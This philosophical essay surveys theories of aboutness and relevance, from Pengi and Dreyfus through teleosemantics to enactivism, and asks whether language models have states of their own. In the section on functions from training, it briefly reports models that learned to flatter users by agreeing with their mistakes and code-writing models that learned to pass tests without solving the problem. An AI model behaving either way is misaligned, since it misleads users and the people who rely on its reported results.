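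Agre allowed that a role can be empty. He said that the-tea-in-the-sip-I-am-taking sometimes refers to a particular bit of tea and sometimes doesn't. Likewise, if somebody has already eaten the slice of cake, the host could still have a state, the-cake-I-am-looking-for, that sends her to the fridge and then to the cupboard, and that would end the search if she found some cake. Pengi could not search this way, since it always sees the whole board and has no memory in which to keep a search going. A machine that could would need that memory and a test for whether it had found the right thing. Adding the test changes the theory. Agre explained what a state is about by the agent's causal relationship with the thing, but the agent has no such relationship with cake that no longer exists, so the state has to be about whatever *would* pass the test.

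The test makes error possible, since a plastic cake might pass it. In the grid, a robot that mistakes a locked door for an unlocked one goes right and gets 6 points instead of 7. We can therefore use the theory to calculate how many points a mistake loses, but it is harder to use it to explain what the mistake is about. When the host pours sour milk into the tea, that milk fills the role of the-milk-I-am-adding. If her state is about whatever fills the role, it is about the sour milk, and she has identified it correctly. To say that she has made a mistake, we need a standard for what is supposed to fill the role, such as milk that is fit to drink. Pengi's designers set the standard for Pengi, but the relevance claim needs a standard that no designer or onlooker has to set. The agent's evolution or history of learning might provide one.

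A thought that serves no present task is the hardest case. Someone making tea may wonder whether a certain dinosaur had feathers. The answer makes no difference to the value of anything she can do in the kitchen, so by the criterion of best values her mind has no need to distinguish the two possibilities.

In a paper written before Pengi and excerpted on Chapman's website Meaningness, Chapman and Agre suggested that abstract reasoning appears late in childhood because it emerges from concrete activity. People might come to do silently what they first did openly, as when a child who has counted on her fingers learns to count in her head. A thought about dinosaurs could then get its aboutness from activities such as dealing with animals, comparing sizes and talking about the past.

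This would require thoughts to have parts that a person can recombine, and Pengi's states have none. The-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty is connected to the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-within-reach only by the way the circuits use them. Agre acknowledged this and said that later schemes might add internal structure if it proved useful. With that addition, the relevance claim would explain where the simplest contents come from, and a separate theory would explain how people combine them. This is more believable, but it no longer implies that *every* thought is about a thing because that thing matters to a task.

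### Dreyfus on robots with fixed interests

Around the same time, Rodney Brooks at MIT was building robots that also worked without a model of the world. He divided the work by activity rather than into stages such as seeing, planning and moving. An early robot had one layer of circuits that kept it away from obstacles, another that made it wander, and a third that sent it towards distant places. He tested each layer on the robot before adding the next, so his method supports the decomposition claim for simple behaviour.

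Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected drink cans from people's desks. The part that found a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Each part responded to changes in the world that the others had caused.

In 1986 some graduate students at MIT invited Dreyfus to give a talk on why AI researchers should study *Being and Time*, and he believed that Agre and Chapman's approach grew partly out of the discussion. In 2007 he thought that Agre had understood one point in Heidegger better than he had. Dreyfus had treated readiness-to-hand as a property of a special class of objects, tools, whereas Agre saw that it concerned what a thing was for in an activity.

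He nevertheless concluded that both approaches had avoided the frame problem without solving it. Brooks's robots responded only to a fixed set of features that their sensors could detect, so they never had to determine what was relevant. Pengi's designers had also decided beforehand everything that could be relevant, and a rule determined its response in each case. Pengi learned nothing, so winning or losing a game could not change what was relevant in the next one. Agre had largely conceded this, saying that he and Chapman had chosen Pengi's categories themselves and that Pengi could not form the new representations it would need if the bees changed their behaviour substantially.

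As an alternative, Dreyfus recommended the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on how rabbits perceive smells. Freeman found that each smell a rabbit had learned produced its own pattern of activity across the whole olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. The pattern depended on what the smell meant to the animal as well as on the chemical. When the rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for the old ones also changed. Dreyfus thought that an animal with such a brain doesn't have to work out what is relevant, because its past successes and failures have already shaped how it responds.

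### Wheeler's reply

Dreyfus made these criticisms in a review of Wheeler's 2005 book *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, which defended a Heideggerian approach to robots. Wheeler answered in 2008 by dividing the frame problem in two. The first part is to explain how a mechanism can act appropriately within a context, and the second is to explain how it can move between contexts that nobody can list in advance.

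Wheeler thinks special-purpose mechanisms are enough for acting within a context. His main example is Barbara Webb's robotic model of how a female cricket finds a mate. The male's song makes the eardrum nearer to him vibrate more strongly, and she turns towards that side. Two nerve cells connect her ears to her movements, and their activity fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the song, so a sound with another rhythm doesn't make her turn. She therefore never has to examine a sound and decide whether it is relevant, and the regress of contexts doesn't begin.

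Dreyfus thought that any mechanism with representations would have to work out which of them were relevant. Wheeler replied by citing a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and his colleagues built in the early 1990s, which moves towards a light while avoiding obstacles. It represents an obstacle only as a direction to steer away from, measured from its own position, and does not store the obstacle's shape or its location in the room. These representations are useful only for steering, so the robot never has to select the relevant ones from a larger store. Wheeler seems to be right, and his example also suggests that Pengi's deictic representations were not what limited it.

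To explain movement between contexts, Wheeler relied on continuous reciprocal causation, in which many parts of a system affect one another at once and each part's contribution keeps changing. He found it in Freeman's account of the brain and in GasNets, small artificial networks whose units also release simulated gases that change how nearby units respond. These networks can reorganise themselves as they run. GasNets had only controlled robots in simple tasks, such as moving to a target, and Wheeler admitted that the evidence was "far from decisive".

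But a system can reorganise itself without doing so appropriately. Freeman compared patterns in the brain to vortices in the weather. The parts of a hurricane also affect one another continuously, but a hurricane isn't sensitive to what is relevant. Wheeler says that selection or learning has to tune the system, which seems to leave most of the explaining to them. His account of the mechanism still matters for the decomposition claim, because he argues that the more the parts of a system change one another, the harder it is to say what any of them does. If he is right, engineers could separately build the mechanisms for acting within a context, as Brooks did, but not whatever moves the system from one context to another.

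### What is left of the objection

Dreyfus was right about Pengi and about Brooks's early robots, but later systems have learned what is relevant to a game. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind described a network that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Nobody gave it categories like the-bee-I-am-attacking. It scored at least three-quarters as much as a professional games tester on more than half of the games. It scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to fetch a key before opening a door. The route to the key is long and dangerous and earns no points, so the network never learned that the key mattered. Other systems have since learned that game.

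These networks learned each game separately, so they were still acting within a context. Language models move between far more contexts than Wheeler's robots, though not always reliably, so the difference Dreyfus saw as one of kind is one of degree.

Dreyfus asked for machines that resemble us because he thought that what is significant to people depends on their needs, bodies and culture, and that nobody could model these in enough detail. At most, his argument shows that a machine without a body like ours would not find the same things significant as we do. Rabbits don't either, yet Dreyfus accepted that the smell of a carrot is significant to them.

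The rabbit's hunger gives it a reason to look for carrots, and no experimenter had to supply that reason. The Atari network learned which things on the screen affected the score, but its engineers had chosen the score as its goal. Anyone who claims that a state is about a thing because the thing matters to the system's task still has to explain what makes that task the system's own.

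## Biological function as the source of tasks and content, 1984 to the present

Rabbits look for carrots because earlier rabbits that looked for food left more offspring than those that didn't, and today's rabbits inherited the habit. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argued that histories like this determine what a creature's states are for, which in turn determines what some of them are about. Her book is the fullest early statement of this view, known as teleosemantics.

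### What a state is supposed to do

For Millikan, the function of a thing is whatever its ancestors did that helps explain why things of that kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Pumping kept animals with hearts alive and the noise didn't, so the function of a heart is to pump. A stopped heart still has this function because its history hasn't changed, so we can say it is failing. A thing can also have a function that it hardly ever performs. Almost no sperm fertilise an egg, but that is still their function, because sperm exist today as a result of the few that did.

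A stomach has a purpose without being about anything, so for Millikan aboutness requires more. Her theory looks for a mechanism that produces a state and another that uses it. The standard example is a frog catching flies. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues at MIT described nerve fibres from the frog's eye that respond when something small and dark moves across its view. On Millikan's theory, their activity gets its content as follows:

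1. The activity makes the frog shoot out its tongue, so the mechanism that controls the tongue is the user of the state.
2. Using the tongue this way helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it brought in food.
3. It could bring in food only if there was food where the tongue went. The user still needs this condition to hold if it is to work as it did in the past.
4. The activity therefore means, roughly, that there is food at that place now.

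If an experimenter rolls a lead pellet past the frog, the frog snaps at it. Its eyes and tongue may be working perfectly, but the condition the user needs is missing, so the state is false whether or not anyone is there to interpret it.

Because a state's content depends on what its user needs and not on what usually causes it, the state can be wrong most of the time. Suppose a rabbit runs whenever it hears a rustle, and a fox causes one rustle in 50. Running uses 1 unit of energy, and staying when there is a fox does harm equivalent to losing 200. Over 50 rustles, a rabbit that always runs loses 50 units and one that always stays loses 200, so running is better even though 49 of the 50 alarms are false. The alarm is about foxes because running was useful only when there was one. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that prey animals may often misrepresent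 predators in this way.

Millikan argues that a theory based on ancestors can explain new thoughts, such as thoughts about feathered dinosaurs, which nobody's distant ancestors had, because a function can involve a general rule. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, illustrates this with the honeybee's dance, which affects other bees through a mapping between the dance and the location of nectar. If the flowers are 40 degrees to the right of the sun, the bee dances 40 degrees to the right of vertical. The rule gives content to a dance at exactly 43.7 degrees, even if no bee has ever danced at that angle, and to a dance about flowers that somebody has since mown.

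The mechanisms that form human concepts may have a similarly general function. If so, a thought about dinosaurs could have content that no ancestor's thought had. But nobody has stated a rule for human concepts, as biologists can for the dance.

### Dretske's appeal to learning

Dretske's idea that a state is about whatever it varies with by natural law had trouble explaining how a state could be wrong. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he added a function that comes from learning. For example, a jay might eat a monarch butterfly that fed on poisonous milkweed as a caterpillar, and vomit. A state in the jay's brain already indicated butterflies with the monarch's pattern. Because the state indicated them, learning now connects it to turning away. Dretske argued that the state then has the function of indicating such butterflies, and that it misrepresents if a fault sets it off when none is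 there.

Dretske accepted that an inborn state can have a function, but he didn't think its meaning could explain an individual's behaviour as a belief's meaning does. Many moths dive when they hear a bat, and natural selection explains why they are wired this way. But if all the bats disappeared, a newly hatched moth would still dive at the sound. What the state indicates during the moth's own life makes no difference to what the moth does, whereas the jay avoids monarchs because of its own experience with them. Millikan doesn't separate inborn from learned states in this way, since the ability to learn is itself a product of selection.

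### Task functions

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea brought selection and learning together in a single account of what a system's task is. An outcome is what he calls a task function if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Something has stabilised it, meaning that the outcome's past effects help explain why the system produces it. This can happen through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or because the outcome helps the individual survive.

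A rat that can find food from any corner of a maze reaches it robustly, and does so because finding food had good effects in the past. Water also reaches the bottom of a hill robustly, but not because getting there had good effects. A polar bear's coat is white because white coats helped bears survive, but it is white whatever the bear senses or does. On Shea's account, a state inside the rat represents the feature of the world whose connection with that state explains how the rat reaches the food.

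Task functions supply the standard that Pengi's roles lacked, so they can explain the host's mistake when she pours sour milk into the tea. She learned to make tea from occasions when people enjoyed drinking it, and adding milk contributed to their enjoyment only if the milk was fresh. Her state is therefore supposed to pick out fresh milk.

Shea's account comes closer to the relevance claim than any other positive theory. It holds that a state is about a thing because the thing matters to a task, and that the system's own history determines what the task is. Shea also requires the right connection between the state and the thing, so a robot has no thoughts about a loose floorboard that it has never detected. However, he designed the account for the states that neuroscientists study, not for a person's beliefs and desires, so applying it to the host's thoughts about milk goes further than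 he did.

### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

In 1990 Jerry Fodor objected that a frog's evolutionary history cannot settle what its internal state is about when it snaps. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were mostly flies, and flies were mostly food. Frogs would therefore have left just as many offspring whether we describe their target as small dark moving things, flies or food. The description we choose determines which snaps are mistakes.

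| If the state means | A lead pellet | An edible moth | A poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fly" | mistake | mistake | correct |
| "food" | mistake | correct | mistake |
| "small dark moving thing" | correct | correct | correct |

This is Scheffler's problem about the thermostat, and evolutionary history helps with it more than Fodor allowed. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through smaller and smaller holes. If only the smallest balls are green, all the balls that reach the bottom will be green, but they got there because they were small. In the same way, frogs that ate flies survived because flies are nutritious, and eating small dark things with no food in them would not have helped. This favours "food" as the content, which is roughly Millikan's answer.

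Karen Neander preferred "small dark moving thing" as the content of the frog's perception. She pointed out that the visual system has its own job in helping to feed the frog, which it does by responding to size, shape and movement, and that it cannot respond to nutrition. Toads with damage to part of the brain strike at large moving objects that they would normally avoid, and biologists explain this as a fault in how the toad recognises prey by its shape and size. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has no such fault. In Neander's view, it has seen the pellet correctly and was unlucky that the pellet was not food.

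Millikan and Neander are partly answering different questions, one about what the tongue needs and the other about what the eye detects. It may also be wrong to expect a single answer for an animal that does the same thing in all three cases. The grid robot had one state for both an unlocked door and a locked door with the key in hand, and a frog may likewise not distinguish flies from food.

People do make such distinctions. *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality* (van Hateren, 2020) gives the example of someone who calls hoverflies wasps because they look alike. She is mistaken even if she does this every time, and her word "wasp" does not mean "wasp or hoverfly". A defender of teleosemantics can reply that a person uses her idea of a wasp in many more ways than a frog uses its state. She avoids the insect, looks it up and accepts correction from people who know more. Each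 of these uses rules out some interpretations, but nobody has shown that together they leave only one.

### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and appears to go on writing his philosophy. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts. It can't recognise his friends, for example, because it has never met them.

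Teleosemantics seems to imply the same, since Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. Many philosophers find this hard to believe of a creature that looks for a glass of water, finds one and drinks it. Van Hateren objects that the theory denies normal intentionality to an organism identical to a normal one and going through identical states. His alternative depends on a process in the living organism that estimates the organism's present and future chances of surviving and reproducing. He admits there is no independent evidence yet that such a process exists.

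One reply is to accept the conclusion and make it less surprising. Dretske imagined that lightning produces a copy of his old car, with a pointer on the dashboard that doesn't move when the fuel runs low. In the original car, this would mean that the fuel gauge was broken. But nobody put the pointer in the copy to show the fuel level, so it isn't failing to do anything. The example is persuasive about gauges but less persuasive about thirst, which doesn't seem to need a history to be a desire for water.

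Millikan and David Papineau replied that teleosemantics is a theory of what aboutness is in the actual world. Imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes like water does not refute the chemists' discovery that water is H₂O. A critic can answer that the discovery is useful because water's composition explains how it behaves, whereas Swampman behaves exactly like Davidson without sharing his history.

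Swampman is a smaller problem for Shea's account. It has no task functions when it first appears, but it begins to acquire them as soon as its actions help to keep it alive or it learns from their results. If it drinks and so survives the afternoon, that history begins to give drinking a task function. The theory still has to deny that Swampman's first sip was about water, but it can accept that much later sips are.

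The Swampman case also applies to engineered systems. If content depends on history, a complete list of a system's parts and their connections does not determine what its states are about, so the strongest kind of reduction fails unless the description includes the components' histories. If a random number generator happened to produce a file identical to a trained language model, no test could tell the two apart, but on a strictly historical theory the randomly generated model's states would be about nothing.

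### Functions that come from training

Training a network is a form of learning from feedback, so it might produce the right kind of functions. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted that it did so in language models, because they learned to predict missing words, and success at this depends on other words rather than on how things are in the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that an internal state can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and the system's history of selection or learning gave it the function of carrying that information. They think language models can carry such information indirectly, through text by people who have dealt with the world. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because of what others have said and written.

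To meet the second condition, they rely mainly on the reinforcement learning that turns a language model into a chatbot. A separate "reward model" learns to predict how human raters would rank the chatbot's answers by standards such as truthfulness, and then scores those answers. States that help the chatbot give true answers persist because of the information they carry, and a false answer is a failure by the training's own standard.

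Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model has aboutness, given that most of the model's abilities come from learning to predict text. But a short period of learning can change what a state is for, as the jay's experience with one bad butterfly did. Coelho Mollo and Millière also observe in a later post on the Brains Blog that the procedure has become increasingly central to what models can do.

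The frog problem is a more serious difficulty. Raters reward answers they believe are true, so training may select states that track what people will approve of. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that both raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake to a correct one. By the reasoning of Sober's toy, a state survived training because it won approval, and truth mattered only insofar as it helped win that approval. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about what kind of link to the world a model needs, but considers the problem unsolved.

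Developers now also train models on tasks where a program checks the result, for example by running the code the model wrote. This removes the rater's opinion, but code can pass the tests without solving the problem, and models have sometimes learned to write such code.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text may be enough in a narrow domain with fixed rules. In 2023 Kenneth Li and his colleagues described a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They could read the discs' positions from its internal states, and when they altered those states, its predictions changed to suit the new position. The states seem to have developed because tracking the board is a good way to predict the next move. Neel Nanda later found that the network distinguishes discs belonging to the player about to move from the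 opponent's, rather than simply black from white. This distinction closely resembles one of Pengi's deictic representations, but nobody had chosen the network's categories.

Grindrod thinks that prediction alone cannot give a model functions that involve the world, because a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing would presumably learn to predict it just as well. That may be true, but on a historical theory, a state's function depends on what explained success in the training that actually took place. The fact that frogs might have evolved in a pond where somebody threw them food pellets doesn't show that our frogs' states have nothing to do with insects. Similarly, if text about cities has its patterns partly because of where the cities are, a state that tracks their locations may have survived training because it tracks them.

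Adding a body to a language model does not automatically give it such functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot whose language model turns an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into a list of steps. Nobody trained the model on whether the robot fetched the apple, so the robot's movements gave the model's states no new function. In their post, they contrast SayCan with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of movement together. Some states in these systems persist because they help the robot choose actions that change the world as intended.

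*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes giving up history altogether when assigning functions to artificial systems. On this account, a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a component's function is what it contributes to that. A component can have a function even if the engineers don't know about it. Roman concrete, for example, lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete do what the Romans used it for. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions would have the function of answering them, even if it learned only to predict text.

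This account suits engineers, who mostly want to know why a model fails at its present job. But it makes the model's intentionality derived, because what its states are about depends on how people use it. If one company used a model to answer questions and another used an identical copy to write fairy tales, the same internal state could have different contents in the two copies, as in Dennett's vending machine. The account therefore can't explain how a task could be the system's own.

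### Words, internal states and minds

Grindrod concludes that language models are not plausible sources of mental intentionality, but that their words can still be meaningful. He uses Millikan's account of language, in which words, like hearts, have functions that explain why they keep being reproduced. People go on using the word "tea" because speakers and hearers both benefit from how hearers respond to it. A particular use of the word inherits this function from earlier uses, whatever the speaker's mental state. An ant whose trail happens to spell "tea" has not produced a word, because the word's history played no part in making the trail. A language model, by contrast, produces "tea" because its training made it sensitive to how people have used the word.

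Grindrod describes the model's position using Gareth Evans's distinction between the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing and add information about it, and the consumers, who rely on what the producers have passed on. Language models are only consumers of every name they use, as everyone alive today is of Aristotle's name.

Grindrod intends the aboutness to belong to the words and not to any mind. His argument counters the claim that a chatbot's sentences are meaningless, but it does not support the relevance claim, which is about the states of the system itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a claim about internal states, but they deny that such states are enough for a mind. They point out that nerve cells in the visual part of the brain represent edges without knowing or understanding anything about edges, and Searle would say the same of the whole network.

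In a comment on the Brains Blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from an ordinary controller, such as a car's cruise control, since engineers adjust both until they work. A defender of task functions could accept that a well-tuned cruise control has a state that is about speed. But if such a simple device can have a state that is about something, then having one is only a very small step towards having a mind.

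A mind's states must also belong to something. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would have the contents in an AI agent that combines a language model with a memory and other software. It might be the model, another part, or the whole assembly while it is running. The question hardly arises for a frog, because missing its prey leaves the whole animal hungry.

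## The argument that only living systems have goals of their own, 2005–2026

Some biologists and philosophers think a system has goals of its own, rather than serving someone else's, only if it must keep rebuilding itself or cease to exist. A frog that keeps missing its prey eventually dies, but a thermostat in a freezing room comes to no harm. On this view, the frog's goals depend on what it must do now to survive, whereas theories of selected function base them on the history of its ancestors.

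The idea owes most to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in the 1960s that a living thing, unlike a stone, exists only as long as it keeps doing something. Suppose a cell has 100 copies of an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and a tenth of the remaining copies break down every hour. If the cell stops making new ones, fewer than half will be left after seven hours. The cell makes each enzyme with the help of other enzymes, which also break down, and all of them depend on a membrane that the cell has to produce too. In the early 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis.

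In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela used Jonas's idea to derive purpose from autopoiesis. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone gives a cell only one standard, which is whether it holds together. He argued that for one situation to be better than another, the cell must also detect that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and respond. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* traces this history and finds a troublesome ambiguity in the theory's notions of value and norm.

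One advantage of the view is that Swampman, the duplicate lightning made by accident, is no longer a difficult case. It has no past, but it will die if it doesn't drink, so water is good for it from the start.

### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed three conditions that are each necessary for being an agent and together sufficient:

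- **Individuality.** The system itself marks the boundary between it and its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone uses them together. In a cell, each process depends on another process in the cell and supports another, so they form a unit whether or not anyone is looking.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its activity, and does not merely undergo what its surroundings do to it.
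- **Normativity.** The system acts according to norms that come from its own organisation, so it can fail by its own standard. Planets can't fail to follow the law of gravity.

The second condition is the hardest to define. The cybernetics essay of 1943 counted a bird soaring on the wind as passive, because the energy comes from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues disagree, since the bird steers with small movements of its wings. Measuring how strongly the two sides influence each other doesn't always help either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way once they are in the air. Their solution uses three equations:

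$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E)\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E)\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of its environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. In the third, the agent's state changes $p$, which is part of $Q$, for some period $T$. The diver's leg muscles change one condition, from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity causes the rest of the dive. They admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable.

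A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor does not follow any of her norms. A cat warming her kitten satisfies one of the kitten's norms, but the cat does the warming. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It swims in fairly straight runs, tumbles at random into new directions, and tumbles less often while the food is getting more concentrated, so it gradually drifts towards the food. The table compares the bacterium with two machines that Barandiaran and colleagues did not assess, a thermostat and a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low.

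| System | Individuality | Source of its activity | Norms of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes. It makes and repairs its own parts, including its membrane. | Yes. It changes how often it tumbles. | Yes. Finding food keeps it in existence. |
| Thermostat | No. Its maker joined the parts, and none of them maintains another. | In a loose sense. It switches the heating. | No. Its owner chose the temperature. |
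| Robot vacuum cleaner | No, for the same reason. | In a loose sense. It steers itself and finds its charger. | No. Its designers chose what it does, including when to recharge. |

The robot is closer to a living thing, because it stops if it doesn't reach its charger. But its owner can charge it a year later and it will work as before, whereas a bacterium that starves for a year is usually dead. Some bacteria, though, form spores that survive for decades with almost no chemical activity, so living things don't have to rebuild themselves at every moment. A defender of the argument can reply that living things have to rebuild themselves whenever they are active, and the robot never has to.

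The case for counting the bacterium as an agent is weaker than it looks. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that the gut bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. Its receptors detect these chemicals whether or not they benefit it. Barandiaran and colleagues require the agent as a whole, rather than a separate module, to regulate what it does, and they treat reflexes as an unsolved problem. If separate mechanisms disqualify a system, many animals will often fail to be agents. If they don't, an agent may contain components that an engineer could build and test separately.

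Many goals don't serve survival. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains most such sacrifices by their benefit to relatives, but this brings evolutionary history back into the account. The host who wants to please her guest is harder to explain, since her life doesn't depend on it. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because habits and social practices can also maintain themselves. A habit of having people to tea grows stronger with each visit and fades if nobody comes. But a smoking habit also maintains itself, and a smoker trying to quit would deny that the habit's norms are hers.

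### Relevance realization

A system that has to stay alive must still work out what matters to its survival, which is the frame problem again. Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, made this problem central to the study of the mind. Relevance realization is their term for the process by which a system comes to treat some things as relevant and ignore the rest.

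*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) explains the approach by comparing relevance with biological fitness. No trait makes an animal fit everywhere. Thick fur, for example, helps in the Arctic but harms in a desert. Darwin could explain how populations come to suit their surroundings without a list of fit traits. The paper argues that relevant things likewise have no property in common, so a theory should explain how relevance arises rather than try to define what is relevant.

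Their explanation is opponent processing, in which two tendencies pull in opposite directions and the balance between them shifts with circumstances. In a passage that the philosopher David Corfield quotes, Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and Vervaeke compare it to the regulation of arousal, which also needs two opposed systems. One trade-off they list is between exploiting what has worked before and exploring something new. If the host is looking for a lemon, one tendency keeps her searching the fruit bowl, where lemons usually are, and another draws her elsewhere. The longer she searches without success, the weaker the first becomes, until she tries the fridge without any part of her having to work out beforehand that it was relevant.

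A program could do this too. Many learning programs usually choose the best option they have found so far and occasionally try a random one. Jaeger and colleagues accept that the 2012 account is still computational, and object mainly that it takes the agent's goals for granted. They need another premise to conclude that agency can't be computed.

### Small worlds and large ones

Jaeger takes this premise from a distinction that the statistician Leonard Savage drew in 1954. Savage imagined a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so the three actions give her six outcomes to compare. Savage used the term "small world" for a situation like this, in which someone can set out all the possibilities.

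Jaeger argues that an algorithm always exists in a small world made up of its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on. People have chosen its variables and its goal, so its problems are all well defined, even if some would take too long to solve. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and it has to define a problem before it can solve it. Jaeger thinks no program can do this, because limiting a search to what is relevant would take another search, which leads to a regress like the one Dreyfus described.

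Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that nobody can list the uses of an object in advance. Agre's coffee mug, for example, became a paperweight when the wind got up. A mug can also trap a spider, measure rice or make a phone's speaker louder, and nobody could have listed the last use before phones existed. The uses have no common feature from which to deduce the next one. Roli and colleagues conclude that algorithms can't handle such uses, and that only organisms can take advantage of new ones.

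### From unlistable uses to uncomputable agency

The whole argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An agent has to pick out what is relevant to its goals, including new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list in advance everything that might turn out to be relevant.
3. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that someone has fixed in advance.
4. So no algorithm can do everything that picking out what is relevant requires.
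5. Organisms do pick out what is relevant, so their agency is not, or not entirely, a computation.

The third step is the weakest, because "fixed in advance" has two meanings. It can mean that a programmer listed every possibility, or only that the programmer fixed the rules and symbols the program uses. Only the second is true of all programs. A pocket calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $10^{143}$ strings of 100 characters, and some of them describe uses for a mug that nobody has thought of. Evolution has also produced new kinds of animals from genes made of only four chemical letters.

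A robot could find a paperweight without a list of paperweights by testing whether it can lift an object and whether the object is heavy enough to keep paper still. A mug or a stone would pass. Somebody would have written that test, but learning systems have found uses for objects that their designers didn't foresee. In 2019 Bowen Baker and his colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to lock the ramps in place so that the seekers couldn't use them to get over walls. The seekers then learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders.

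Jaeger could reply that the simulated world is small because its rules allowed riding on boxes from the start. By that reasoning our world is small too, because the laws of physics have always allowed every use of a mug.

A 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell is harder to dismiss because it used real transistors rather than only a simulation. A program searched for arrangements of the transistors that would produce a regular electrical oscillation. One circuit it found produced no oscillation itself, but picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. Jaeger says that a robot's contact with the world depends on sensors that people have supplied, but nobody had supplied this circuit with a radio receiver. The experiment therefore counts against the claim about unlistable uses, but not the claim about goals, since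 the engineers had still chosen the goal.

The last step has a problem too. According to Jaeger, even a bacterium can deal with relevance, because it has evolved mechanisms that tell food from poison. But *E. coli* does this with five types of receptor and very few kinds of movement. If that is enough, a machine with five sensors could do as much, and if it isn't, not all organisms have the ability. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that evolution, not a programmer, gave the bacterium its mechanisms. That is true, but where the mechanisms came from doesn't settle whether they compute. Evolved mechanisms stop the regress, as trained attention does in a language model.

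Roli and colleagues also argue that an algorithm's actions don't arise from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper “How Organisms Come to Know the World”* replied that a language model's weights are such a history, because it acquired them in training. This reply works if history means memory, but not if the system has to have built its own body.

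Jaeger and colleagues support their conclusion with work by the biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithm can fully model a system whose parts all produce one another. They compare this with Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some truths unprovable. Rosen's argument is disputed. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed the circular organisation he described in a computable language, and Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production. He still expects any simulation of an organism to be incomplete. But simulations of hurricanes are also incomplete, and hurricanes have no goals, so being impossible to simulate completely can't be what makes something an agent.

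These objections don't refute the claim about goals. Jaeger thinks that nothing is relevant to an algorithm, because it can't want or need anything. Someone can store, delete and reload it without affecting how it performs. According to *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he still held in July 2026 that a basic difference between organisms and AI is the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. This argument doesn't depend on agency being uncomputable. Just as Searle's simulated rainstorm gets no one wet, a program might imitate every step of an organism's self-repair without having anything to lose.

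### Machines that maintain themselves

If organisms differ from machines in having something to lose, engineers could try to build machines that also have something to lose. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether this is possible. Jaeger considers it very unlikely with present computers, and thinks a machine with general intelligence is more likely to come from a biology laboratory.

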